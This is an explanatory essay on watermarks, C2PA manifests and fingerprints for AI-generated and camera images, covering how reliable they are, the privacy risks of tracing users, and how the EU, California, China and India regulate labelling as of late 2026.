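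Watermarks in general do less well in independent comparisons. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 watermarks against 34 kinds of alteration. Many recent designs survived moderate compression, small crops and changes in brightness, which are much of what happens to a picture in ordinary sharing, but no design survived every alteration. Under the strongest attacks, marks that a generator builds in while making the picture generally lasted better than marks that software adds afterwards, which are the only kind a camera photograph can have.

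Some simple watermarks fail even without an attacker. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* found that a common distortion completely erased three of them while leaving the picture looking acceptable. TrustMark, a newer watermark, often stayed readable.

Removing the visible mark from an AI-generated image may not hide its origin. In five tests by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, Google's Gemini chatbot recognised Google-made images every time after the visible mark had been removed. But according to Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication*, skilled attackers such as governments and organised criminals are likely to be able to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints.

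A watermark also needs a detector that readers can use. In August 2026, when laws in California and the EU had just begun to require such tools, Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 companies. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

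### What recovery costs

A manifest recovered through a watermark or fingerprint is often weaker evidence than one still in its file. *Media Integrity and Authentication* rates only 20 of 60 combinations of manifest, watermark and fingerprint results as high confidence. In all 20, the file exactly matches the hash in a valid manifest, which was either in the file or retrieved through a watermark.

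Recompressing a picture breaks that match, and Microsoft then rates the recovered record as low confidence because somebody may also have changed the picture in a way that matters. Microsoft doesn't consider fingerprints a route to high confidence, though it recommends them to investigators who can compare the pictures themselves. Recovery therefore works best on a file that has lost its metadata but is otherwise unchanged, and pictures on social media often don't fit that description.

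Recovering a removed provenance record can also harm people who had a good reason to remove it, because a watermark is as hard to remove for them as for someone passing off a fake. Suppose an activist uses an AI tool to replace a witness's face in a photograph. The tool watermarks the image with a hidden identifier, and its maker logs which account received that identifier. The activist deletes the manifest and, to be safe, posts a screenshot. This precaution works 70% of the time if the identifier survives 30% of screenshots, but only 1% of the time if it survives 99%.

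A fingerprint is even harder to remove because it is stored in a database rather than in the file. The activist would have to know that a database held an entry for the picture and persuade the database's operator to delete it.

Designers can avoid part of this problem. A fixed "AI-made" mark identifies nobody, but it can't link to a particular manifest. A company that also wants to recover manifests could add a random number that points to a stored record, which the user can delete. After deletion, the number would stay in the pixels but no longer link to anything, unless the company had also put it in an account log. Camera photographs don't need an AI warning, so a camera should add a durable identifier only if the photographer asks for one.

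### What a missing label tells a reader

Suppose AI companies mark 80% of AI images at source, and 30% of those marks survive until a reader sees the picture. The share of AI images that arrive with a label is

0.8 × 0.3 = 24%

The other 76% arrive without one. Now a reader comes across an unlabelled picture that, before checking, seemed equally likely to be AI-made or real. If nobody ever labels a real picture as AI, the chance that this one is AI-made is

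(0.5 × 0.76) / (0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 43%

The reader started at 50%, so the missing label has barely changed their estimate. If both figures rise to 95%, about 90% of AI images arrive labelled, and the chance that an unlabelled image is AI-generated falls to about 9%.

| Situation | AI images that arrive labelled | Chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| 80% marked, 30% of marks survive | 24% | 43% |
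| Deepfakes in public posts, 2026 | 33% | 40% |
| Upload test, September 2026 | 61% | 28% |
| 95% marked, 95% of marks survive | 90% | 9% |

The two middle rows use figures from Rijsbosch and colleagues in the same formula. Their upload test used fresh files from well-known tools, so 61% is probably too optimistic for everyday use. They also searched the four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined 400 of the resulting posts by hand. Of the 43 deepfakes they identified, only 14 had a platform label. The deepfakes in their whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

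If only 9% of unlabelled pictures were AI-generated, a missing label would be useful evidence that a picture was real. This would help honest photographers, but it would also help forgers who remove labels. A forger gains little by removing a label when most AI images have none, but when 90% are labelled, removing it puts the fake among pictures that readers have good reason to trust.

### Making real pictures look fake, and fake ones real

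A false or misleading record can do more harm than a missing one. *Media Integrity and Authentication* describes "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real.

In one example, somebody takes a genuine photograph of a politician and uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to the sky. The tool signs the result with a manifest that accurately records that AI modified part of the picture. If a platform reduces this to an "AI" badge, the politician can dismiss real evidence as fake. Microsoft recommends showing where the edit was made and, if possible, a small copy of the original. Viewers could then see that AI had changed only the sky.

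In the opposite attack, someone removes the marks from an AI picture and signs it as a camera photograph, perhaps with a stolen certificate. A checking tool can catch the stolen certificate only if somebody has reported the theft and the tool's list of trusted signers is up to date. The Nikon forger got a similar result without stealing anything. A simpler deception, which needs no signature, is to change the date in ordinary photo metadata so that an old disaster appears to be happening now. A poorly designed tool will display the false date.

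Microsoft advises the makers of checking tools to consider showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving weaker signals to investigators. This advice makes sense for a watermark detector that returns only "AI" or "not found", because such a bare answer lets the first attack work.

The advice causes problems for cameras. An AI company can sign in a secure data centre whose operators have strong reasons to keep the records accurate, but a camera's owner controls the device and may be the forger. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a conventional device that signs offline can't produce high-confidence results unless its hardware keeps the signing process out of the owner's reach. Current phones can do this fairly well, but ordinary PCs would need major changes to their software.

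Applied strictly, the rule would give readers the best evidence about pictures made by AI companies and the worst about a picture that a witness took with an old camera in a place without signal. Microsoft would apply the rule less strictly and still have tools show valid records from offline devices. It accepts that online signing is neither possible nor desirable in many dangerous situations, but leaves the wording of any caution to further research. A plain sentence such as "This camera signed the picture, but its owner could have tampered with the camera" would be better for the witness than showing nothing, and more useful to the reader than a badge.

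Microsoft also worries that people will start to disbelieve genuine media that has no provenance. It mainly proposes better public education and research into how tools display results, neither of which will help a witness whose footage is already in dispute.

### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

Tools usually check manifests and watermarks separately, so a file can pass both checks even when the results contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) set out the possible combinations in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* and built examples to test them.

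| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| No valid manifest | No evidence either way | The watermark alone indicates AI |
| Valid manifest | The manifest is the only evidence | Consistent if the manifest discloses AI, contradictory if it doesn't |

The researchers generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, and made a second set marked with Pixel Seal, a 256-bit watermark from Meta. They then made two signed versions of the marked set, one with a manifest that disclosed the AI model and one with a misleading manifest that said a photo editor had edited the picture and gave no source type. Finally, they made three more sets by compressing, cropping or simulating a screenshot of each marked picture, and attached the misleading manifest to the results. This produced 3,500 test images.

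The misleading manifest left out a field that the honest one included, and it also named a different program and a different action, although Nemecek and colleagues say the two versions differ only by the missing field. The Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking tool displayed the sample picture as human-edited and did not mention AI. It warned only that it didn't recognise the issuer, because the researchers had signed with a certificate they made themselves.

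The watermark detector, by contrast, read an average of 99.9% of the bits correctly in marked images and 50.2% in unmarked ones, about what chance would give. It counted a watermark as present when more than 75% of the bits matched, a level that 256 random bits would reach less than once in a trillion tries. Even after compression, cropping and simulated screenshots, the lowest score for a marked image was 90.2%. A simple joint check of whether the manifest was valid, whether it disclosed AI use and whether a watermark was present sorted all 3,500 images correctly.

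The perfect score came under favourable conditions. The researchers used one strong watermark, knew exactly which bits to look for and included no real photographs. They also didn't test forging an AI watermark onto a genuine signed photograph. The joint check would classify that photograph as fake, so the forgery would be another reversal attack. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* more cautiously treats a disagreement between the signature and the watermark as a reason to investigate.

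Such a contradiction can also arise without dishonesty. Suppose someone finds an AI picture on a platform that has stripped its manifest, crops it in a C2PA-capable program and exports it. The program finds no earlier record, so it signs an accurate record of the crop. Nemecek and colleagues suggest requiring programs to check for a watermark before signing. This would catch many innocent mistakes, but the program would need access to many companies' detectors and might have to send unpublished pictures to those companies, which a newsroom with a confidential source could not allow.

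### Who gets caught

If people can remove marks this easily, the marks will mostly make honest and careless users accountable. Suppose people post 900 harmless AI images and 100 meant to deceive. Marks survive on 80% of the harmless images, because few people try to remove them, and on 10% of the deceptive ones.

| | Posted | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 900 | 720 | 180 |
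| Deceptive | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 730 | 270 |

Deceptive images are 10% of all images posted, but 1.4% of labelled images and a third of unlabelled ones. If each mark also contained a user's identifier, anyone able to decode it could trace the makers of 720 harmless images and 10 deceptive ones.

Real posts are at least consistent with this. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that AI content was much more likely to have a label when they searched for terms such as "madewithai" than when they searched for politics or disasters. People who advertise their use of AI have little reason to hide it, but the tags might also have helped the platforms detect the AI content.

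Defenders of labelling can reply that most misleading media spreads through carelessness. Someone posts a striking AI picture without saying what it is, others share it, and nobody tries to remove the provenance mark. If they are right, marks would still prevent most of the confusion, even though deceivers can easily defeat them.

Some of the evidence supports this. Of the 141 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues judged to be AI-generated or computer-rendered, 31 still had a visible AI mark in the picture, in 14 cases only Gemini's small sign in the corner. A determined deceiver would probably have removed the mark. Platform failures also explain many missing labels. In the upload test, nobody removed any marks, yet the platforms left 39% of uploads unlabelled. Among the deepfakes found through searches on risky topics, 67% had no label. If those deepfakes came from a similar mix of tools,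 the platforms' own failures could account for more than half of the missing labels.

But the mix of tools may well have differed, and none of the platform tests measured why people posted the media. The sample also contained fabricated war footage and deepfake segments hidden inside longer videos, which are hard to attribute to carelessness. These tests don't prove that most misleading media spreads carelessly, though the claim is plausible.

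Even if the reply is true, it leaves out the difference between making a fake and spreading it. A deceiver has to remove the mark only once. If 10,000 careless people then share the clean copy, their copies won't have the mark either. A platform might still recognise the picture from a fingerprint that the AI company had stored, but not if the deceiver made it with an open model at home.

Labels therefore work best when the picture's maker was careless or honest. There are enough such people to justify marking AI output by default, and platforms could label many more files by reading the marks already in them. But forgetting to say that a picture was AI-made is no reason to trace the person who made it.

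## What labelling laws require, and whether they require names

None of the labelling laws in the European Union, California, China and India requires an AI-made file to name the person who made it. All four put the main duty on the companies that supply AI tools, and the required marks describe the tool. But California, China and India also require some kind of unique identifier, which a company with account records may be able to use to identify the user.

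The EU's labelling rule, Article 50 of its AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026. California passed its AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024, but a later law, AB 853, postponed its start to the same day. China's labelling measures have applied since September 2025. India added synthetic media to its rules for internet companies in February 2026.

| | EU | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
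| In force since | 2 August 2026; older AI systems had until 2 December | 2 August 2026; platforms follow in January 2027 and new cameras in January 2028 | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Who must mark | Providers of AI systems; professional users must also disclose deepfakes | Makers of AI generators with over 1 million monthly users | AI services; people who post AI content must declare it | Services that create realistic synthetic media; users of large platforms must declare it |
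| What the mark must contain | That AI made or altered the content; the Code of Practice adds a signature and time-stamp | Company, system and version, time and date, identifier | That AI made the content, the service's name or code, content number | Visible label, plus metadata that identifies the tool |
| Unique identifier? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but apparently for the tool |
| User's identity in the mark? | Not required; guidelines advise against it | Not required; detection tools may not show it | Not required | Not required |
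| Who must keep marks? | Code signatories, in files their AI systems process | Large platforms, from January 2027 | Everyone, if removal would be malicious | Services that create the media |
| Logs | Optional, for a limited time | No requirement | At least six months | Registration details for 180 days after an account closes |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Set by other laws | Possible loss of protection from liability for users' content |

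### The EU asks how, not who

Article 50 requires companies that provide AI systems to mark artificial images, video, sound and text in a machine-readable format, and to make them detectable as artificial. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains no requirement to identify the user. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the marking duty. The law gave companies with systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, and that deadline has just passed.

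The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower.

People and organisations that use AI professionally have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes. This duty doesn't apply to private use, so a student who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate doesn't have to label it. The company behind the tool still has to mark it.

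In guidelines adopted on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) says that marking "focuses on how the content has been created", not on who created it. Companies should not process information about the creator for marking or detection, and they don't have to record a file's full history.

Under the guidelines, blurring or pixelating a face counts as standard editing, so an AI tool that does only this need not mark the picture. A tool that replaces the face must mark it. An activist who wants to protect a witness may therefore be able to avoid a durable watermark by blurring the witness's face.

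Many AI companies rely on a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 June, for the technical details. By 18 November the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories, 103 of them for the part on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Commission has assessed the Code as adequate. Companies that don't sign must comply with Article 50 in some other way.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) calls for at least two layers of marking for most images, video and sound. One layer is metadata that records whether AI made or altered the content, and the company must sign and time-stamp this metadata. The other is an invisible watermark. The Code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC says that only C2PA currently meets the metadata criteria.

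The Code doesn't require a unique number for each file. It encourages companies to add their own name, the AI system's name, the time of creation and the type of edit, "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If a user asks to include personal details, the company should preferably put them in a separate part of the metadata. IPTC interprets this as encouragement to use CAWG's metadata assertions. Keeping the details separate should make it easier to remove a name later without removing the AI label.

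Fingerprinting and logging are optional. The first draft required them "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields. Companies that choose to use them must limit them to the AI system's output, respect the protection of journalists' sources, and give users control over what is logged and how long it is kept. They must also delete logs of output once the logs have served their purpose. The Code sets no maximum number of days, and it states that it creates no general duty to log prompts.

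These are good protections against tracing people through the mark, but they don't cover every record an AI company keeps. The guidelines aren't binding, and their advice against processing creators' information concerns only marking and detection. A company may keep account records for billing or to investigate abuse, as long as it complies with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. If those records include each file's hash, the company can trace a file to a user's account without putting anything about the user in the mark.

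### Keeping marks and checking them

When someone feeds a marked file into a signatory's AI system, the company must use its best efforts to preserve the existing metadata marks. It must also forbid its customers from intentionally removing such marks, although makers of open-source systems only have to advise against it. Exceptions cover legitimate processing, such as security audits and research. An activist who deletes a manifest to protect a witness might break the AI company's terms of use, though the activist could argue that this purpose is also legitimate.

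Social media platforms have no equivalent duty under Article 50. The European Commission only encourages them to preserve marks, so a company can comply fully and still see the platforms strip its metadata.

Bontcheva and colleagues pay more attention to the privacy of people who check files. Signatories must offer detection tools, normally for free, and delete an uploaded file immediately after checking it. They may keep minimal traffic logs for a limited time to prevent abuse, so an editor who checks a leaked picture could still leave a trace. The Code encourages signatories to make their detection software easy to run locally, which would avoid this, but allows them to offer an online service alone.

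By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to use different companies' watermark detectors together. One option is a publicly readable "signpost" in the file that indicates which detector to use. An editor could then send a confidential picture to one company instead of trying every company in turn. According to Freshfields, the second draft made a publicly readable watermark compulsory, whereas the final Code makes it one of several options. This change made the Code worse for newsrooms with confidential sources.

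### What WITNESS wanted from the Code

WITNESS took part in the working groups and responded to every draft. WITNESS's *Privacy-First Transparency* (2026) criticises the first draft for not mentioning privacy. It warns that persistent identifiers could let others identify and profile people or link their activities across settings, and recommends leaving personally identifiable information out of marks by default.

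Commenting on the second draft, WITNESS proposed making information about the tools, models and sequence of edits compulsory, and protecting by default any information that leads back to a person or an original source file. Companies could also remove personal details from existing records at the person's request. The second draft had made the entire history optional, which WITNESS thought sacrificed transparency to deal with a privacy risk.

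The final Code discourages including sensitive information in metadata, but it includes neither the compulsory history nor an explicit exception for redacting personal details. WITNESS (2026) calls the Code "real progress" but objects that it requires only a "made by AI" flag. WITNESS also wants independent oversight and compulsory marking for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. But it also defends a "right to remain unverified".

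A C2PA certificate already names the product or company that signed the file, so the flag provides slightly more information than WITNESS suggests. But the Code doesn't guarantee readers a history of later edits, and WITNESS is right that this history would often be more informative than the flag.

Making the history compulsory would carry a risk that WITNESS described in its war crimes scenario. The name of a little-used program counts as information about tools, but it can still identify a group. WITNESS's proposal would be safer if companies could leave out details that only a few people share.

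### California requires a number but limits who sees it

SB 942 covers image, video and audio generators with more than one million monthly visitors or users. Each file must contain a hidden disclosure with the company's name, the AI system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The disclosure may instead link to a permanent web page with this information. As far as technically feasible, the disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. The number Microsoft Paint hides in its pictures is one way to meet the identifier requirement.

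California's law distinguishes personal from system provenance data. Personal provenance data includes personal information and any unique information about a device, system or service that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. System provenance data describes the type of tool or the content's authenticity, and nobody could reasonably associate it with a user. The company's free detection tool must show any system provenance data it finds but must not show personal provenance data.

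Under these definitions, the required identifier looks like system data if the company keeps no record of who received it, but arguably becomes personal data if the company stores it next to an account. The company would then have to put the identifier in the file while preventing its own tool from showing it to users. A court could still demand the account record. SB 942 neither requires companies to keep such a record nor forbids it.

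The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company with one violation that lasted a year would owe $1.825 million, a small sum for a large AI company.

From 1 January 2027, AB 853 requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. They must tell users when the data reliably indicates that a file came from an AI generator or a camera, and let users inspect the system provenance data. As far as technically feasible, they must not knowingly strip this data or digital signatures. If platforms comply, many more files should keep their provenance data.

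This could let people link Mara's pictures to each other, because her camera signs them all with the same certificate. The certificate is unique to her device, so it arguably counts as personal provenance data, but a platform can't delete it and keep a signature that readers can check. AB 853 doesn't specify which duty comes first. Until now, a platform that stripped her manifest unintentionally protected her from anyone comparing certificates. One-use certificates like those on the Pixel would let platforms keep the signature without publicly linking her pictures.

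From January 2027, AB 853 also prohibits websites that host AI generators for download from knowingly offering ones that omit the required disclosures. This goes further than the EU's Code, which only encourages model developers to add watermarks. The rule won't affect unmarked models that people have already downloaded, and users may still be able to remove the marking code.

From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and sound recorders must give users of new devices the option of a hidden disclosure and switch it on by default. The disclosure contains the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. The law doesn't require a serial number, a location or the owner's name.

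### China and India have identity rules elsewhere

China's measures require a visible label on content that might mislead the public and a hidden label in the metadata. The hidden label marks the file as AI-generated and contains the service's name or code and a content number. Watermarks are optional. When a platform finds this metadata, it must add a visible notice and record its own name or code, along with a content number. A file can therefore contain one number from the AI service and another from the platform.

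Users may ask for a copy without the visible label. The service must first explain the user's responsibilities, then keep additional logs for at least six months, including information about who received the copy.

The measures do not require a name in the file. However, China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", which cover AI-generated and AI-altered media, require services to verify people's identities before letting them publish, for example through a phone or identity card number. China's cybersecurity law also requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. A content number can therefore link a picture to an account with a verified owner.

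China's labelling measures forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or providing tools to do so. The word "maliciously" could exempt a person who removes a label to protect a witness, but Chinese officials would decide what it means. The measures set no fines and refer instead to the penalties in other laws.

India's rules apply to realistic synthetic media and exclude routine editing done in good faith. Services that create such media must add a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier. The identifier is meant to identify the service's "computer resource", meaning the tool. A company could arguably comply by using the same number for all of a tool's pictures, which would reveal nothing about the user. It could also use a new number for each picture, since the rules don't forbid it. Either way, the company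 must not let people remove or suppress the identifier.

Of the four labelling schemes, only India's expressly provides for disclosing a user's identity to a victim. Companies must warn users that if they break the rules on synthetic media, the company may identify them to a victim who complains, in accordance with applicable law. This could help the classmate in the deepfake case, who might otherwise have to go to court to learn who made the picture. It could also help an official who claims to be the victim of a satirical image. The warning doesn't give complainants an unlimited right to names, so disclosure depends largely on how companies and courts apply the other laws it refers to.

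India's wider rules also require internet companies to give information to authorised government agencies within 72 hours of a written order. A company that doesn't comply with the rules risks losing its protection from liability for what users post.

### How a number becomes a name

A random number in a picture contains no information about its maker. Suppose Tulip Image has a million users and puts the number *u* in a picture. Without other records, an investigator is left with about 20 bits of uncertainty (log₂ 1,000,000) about which user made it. To get from the number to a name, the investigator needs two lists:

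account = L(u)

name = R(account)

*L* is Tulip's log of which account received each number, and *R* is a register of the people behind the accounts. With *L* alone, the investigator can identify the account, reducing the uncertainty from 20 bits to zero, but the account may contain only a disposable email address. Real-name registration supplies *R*. If Tulip never creates *L*, the investigator cannot trace the number to an account, even in a country with perfect registration records.

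Leaving out the unique identifier helps less than it seems to while the file is intact. A signed file already contains a hash and a signature that are almost certainly unique, and Tulip could store either next to the account. Even the time may be enough. If Tulip makes *r* pictures a second and the recorded time is accurate to *t* seconds, the number of matching entries in its log is about

r × t

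If a service makes ten pictures a second and the record gives the time to within one second, about ten entries match, leaving 3.3 bits of uncertainty. A small service that makes one picture a minute would usually find only one matching entry. If the record gave only the date, 864,000 of the larger service's entries would match.

The unique identifier matters most when only the watermark is left, as can happen with a screenshot. Under the EU's Code, the watermark can be the same in every picture. California requires a disclosure that is extremely hard to remove, which gives companies a reason to put the unique identifier, or a link to it, in the pixels.

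How long a company keeps its log also matters. If a complaint arrives 90 days after someone made the picture, a company that deletes entries after 30 days has nothing to hand over. Keeping them for six months would avoid this.

### The same picture under four laws

Suppose a resident uses Tulip Image to make a realistic picture of the mayor taking a bribe, intending it as satire, and posts it under a pseudonym on a large platform. Three months later the mayor sees a screenshot and wants to know who made the original. Assume Tulip keeps account logs for a year to investigate abuse, asks only for an email address unless the law requires more, and puts in its marks only what each law requires. Assume also that the number California requires is in the watermark and survives the screenshot. Tulip might refuse to make the picture in China and India, since both require services to guard against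 unlawful content, but assume it makes the picture there too.

| | What the screenshot can still contain | How someone could trace the maker | Who could get a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A watermark shared by all Tulip pictures | Find the original post, or match the picture to a stored fingerprint | A court or authority, if the account records lead to a person |
| California | A watermark with a unique number | Look up the number in Tulip's log | A court or someone with a valid legal order, if the email address leads to a person |
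| China | A visible label | Find the original post and the platform's records | The authorities, from the verified account |
| India | A visible label | Find the original post and the platform's records | An authorised agency, or possibly the mayor, if the account records lead to a person |

With the original file, Tulip could probably use the identifier, hash or time to find the maker's account under any of the four laws. With only a screenshot, the result depends on the law. In California the screenshot leads directly to an entry in Tulip's log, although the resident might still be anonymous if they used a disposable email address. In China the screenshot contains less information, but once the authorities find the original post, they can identify the account's owner.

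The EU's rules best protect the resident from being traced through the mark itself, but they can't prevent a platform from recognising the original post. If Tulip deleted its account logs after 30 days, the number California requires would no longer identify an account either. In China, Tulip would have to keep its network logs for at least six months, so the mayor's complaint would arrive before they were deleted.

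## Whether voluntary labelling can spread without becoming an identity requirement

None of the four labelling laws requires a file to name its maker. The worry is about what happens later, once nearly every file carries a signed record. Written out as an argument, it has five steps:

1. Voluntary labels stay too rare to be useful.
2. Laws, software defaults and platforms therefore make labels nearly universal.
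3. Unsigned media then becomes suspect, or platforms show it to fewer people.
4. Governments and companies can add identity to the same records without changing the standard.
5. So speaking publicly comes to require identifying oneself.

Parts of this are already happening. But universal signing would require everyone to identify themselves only if there were no accepted way to sign without a name, and nobody has yet decided whether there will be one.

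### How rare the labels are

IPTC runs a crawler that visits news sites every month, opens up to 20 recent articles on each and examines the main picture. In July 2026 it found manifests in 15 of 6,845 pictures, or 0.22%, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. The other four had IPTC's name on them, and four of the 15 pictures came from IPTC's website. No camera maker or newspaper was among the signers. By 1 November the share had risen to 0.54%, or about 40 of 7,350 pictures from 477 publishers, according to IPTC's *Metawatch*.

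Goedecke, in *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, gives a similar figure for the picture-analysis site FotoForensics, which finds signatures on roughly 600 of the 900,000 pictures it processes each year (0.07%). Nearly all of the signed pictures are AI-generated.

The crawler probably misses some signed photographs because it checks only the published copies. IPTC's *About Metawatch* says it is rarely possible to tell whether a publisher never embedded the metadata or a delivery network stripped it. Even ordinary captions and credits seldom survive. The company IMATAG found a credit or copyright notice in 8% of editorial pictures in 2018, and IPTC found one in 7.7% in September 2026.

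IPTC's counts of publishers that keep photo metadata are the best evidence that voluntary labels stay rare. Photographers want credit and the metadata needs no cryptography, yet keeping it was no more common after eight years. Across four of its 2026 runs, IPTC counted nine publishers that began to keep metadata and eighteen that stopped. A publisher can keep it if it wants to, as USA Today did when it went from 0% in 2019 to 95%.

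Labels can still be useful while they are rare, although viewers can't conclude anything from a missing one. IPTC says that Ukraine's public broadcaster signs its journalism and that a Japanese broadcaster has used C2PA in production for a year. A viewer who finds a valid signature on a Ukrainian news clip learns where it came from, even if few other broadcasters sign.

### Labels that nobody chose

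Signing is spreading much faster where users don't have to do anything. AI companies now mark their output because the law requires it. Google's Pixel 10 signs every JPEG taken with its camera app, and Lynch and Hanna add that Google Photos attaches a record to any JPEG edited with AI. Goedecke, writing in mid-2026, knew of no other phone that signed photographs by default, and the iPhone didn't sign them at all. But California will require new phones and cameras to offer signing, on by default, from 2028.

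Suppose every phone sold anywhere from January 2028 signs by default, and that people replace a quarter of all phones each year, at random. After *t* years the share of phones that sign is

1 − 0.75ᵗ

This gives 44% after two years, 68% after four and 90% after eight. If a tenth of owners then turn signing off and platforms lose a fifth of the records, only about 65% of photographs will reach viewers with a record, even in 2036. So nearly all AI output may be marked soon, but the same probably won't be true of genuine photographs for a decade, which leaves time to settle the rules.

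### The dispute over Photoshop 2027

In November 2026 The New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on its assignments. The Verge reported the instruction, and Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026) quotes that report. The newspaper warned that new features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and could leave metadata identifying photographs as AI-generated.

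*Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the email came from Meaghan Looram, the Times's director of photography, and Josh Haner, one of the department's deputies. They did not name a feature in it, and nobody has identified a Times photograph with a wrong label.

Adobe, citing laws in California and the EU, states that its apps attach C2PA metadata whenever someone uses a qualifying generative tool, and that users can't turn this off. The record may include the app, the AI model, whether AI made or only modified the picture, the date and time, and a unique content identifier. It does not include the user's name. As with Microsoft Paint, the identifier could be used to identify a customer if Adobe stored it with account records.

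Photoshop also has optional Content Credentials, which record the editing history only if the user enables them. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) describes a complaint from a user of Lightroom, another Adobe program, who had turned Content Credentials off but still found an AI label on photographs edited with the Generative Remove tool. A moderator on Adobe's forum replied that this was by design.

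In practice, it is hard to know which tools trigger an AI label. The Verge suggests that even older ones, such as automated selection, may now be part of the AI suite. Adobe says its traditional AI features don't trigger the label. That rule is clear in principle, but hard to follow when the same tool can work with or without generative AI. Brinsa cites Photoshop's Remove tool, which since 2024 has had an automatic mode that determines whether to use generative AI.

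Brinsa also tested Photoshop 2027 with Generative Fill, a tool that adds AI-made content. Every JPEG, PNG and WebP file carried the AI record, even with both credential settings at "None". Only a BMP file did not, because that format has nowhere to store it. The test confirms that the label is compulsory. It does not show that the label appears on pictures whose editors never knew they were using AI, since few people use Generative Fill by accident. The compulsory label also does little to hinder a forger, who can export a BMP.

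The Times helped found the Content Authenticity Initiative, and in 2021 its research team built a prototype that traced a photograph from camera to publication. But it worries that an accurate record of a small edit could become a misleading label. In 2024, for example, Meta put "Made with AI" on photographs that people had only retouched. After photographers complained, it changed the wording to "AI info" and later moved the label for edited pictures into a menu.

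The wording matters because AI labels make people doubt things that are true. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and Britain. People rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether or not the headlines were true and whether or not AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

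Readers of the Times' own website might never receive Adobe's label. IPTC found no credit metadata on the pictures it sampled there in 2026, and IMATAG found none in 2019. If the site also strips C2PA records, the label would matter mostly for copies of the photograph that circulate elsewhere.

The dispute supports the claim that voluntary labels can quickly become compulsory. Adobe rolled out automatic records in August, and by November one of the world's best-known newspapers was telling people which version of Photoshop to use. The dispute also shows that a newspaper can reject a tool but its freelancers have to accept its decision, just as WITNESS's fictional filmmaker had to use the software her distributors required.

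Staying on Photoshop 2026 satisfies the Times but doesn't guarantee an unlabelled file, because Adobe may have added the labels there too. A better remedy is the "Photoshop Neutral" without generative AI that the photojournalist Palmer (2025) requested from Adobe. It would add nothing that the labelling laws require to be marked, and photographers wouldn't have to guess what a button does.

### What a missing signature comes to mean

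Gordon Pennycook and colleagues named the "implied truth effect" in 2020. In an experiment with 5,271 people, they showed true and false news headlines and put fact-checkers' warnings on some of the false ones. The warnings made people trust the marked headlines less and the unmarked ones more, apparently because they took the lack of a warning as a sign that a headline had passed a check.

In a second experiment, researchers asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. People who saw no warnings would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some false headlines had warnings, people would consider sharing 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the false headlines without warnings. For another group, the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, and the implied truth effect disappeared and even slightly reversed.

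Lynch and Hanna cite the effect to explain why the Pixel signs ordinary photographs. If companies label only AI pictures, people will wrongly assume that everything else is real. Google therefore wants to divide media into files with verifiable proof of how they were made and files without it. This answers the implied truth effect well, but it puts a witness with an old phone in the same group as a forger. The slight reversal in the experiment could harm that witness.

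A fact-checker's verdict on a headline is a stronger claim than a camera's signature on a photograph. Kevin Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington and Adobe ran a more realistic test in 2023, showing 595 people provenance information on social media posts. Incomplete or invalid provenance sometimes led people to disbelieve honest media. A file with no record at all may affect people differently.

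Careful readers would also become suspicious. Let *s* be the share of genuine photographs that arrive signed and *f* the share of fakes that arrive with a record. If a picture seemed equally likely to be genuine or fake beforehand, the chance that an unsigned one is genuine is

(1 − s) / [(1 − s) + (1 − f)]

| Genuine photographs signed | Fakes with a record | Chance that an unsigned picture is genuine |
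|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 0% | 49.9% |
| 50% | 0% | 33% |
| 90% | 0% | 9% |
| 90% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |

At the July 2026 rate, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a photograph is fake. If 90% of genuine photographs were signed and no fakes were, a missing signature would reduce an even chance that a photograph is genuine to about 9%. The last row is more hopeful, because if records are equally common on genuine and fake pictures, a reader can learn nothing from a missing one. But people who intend to deceive will remove AI labels, so the fakes that matter most will usually be closer to the third row.

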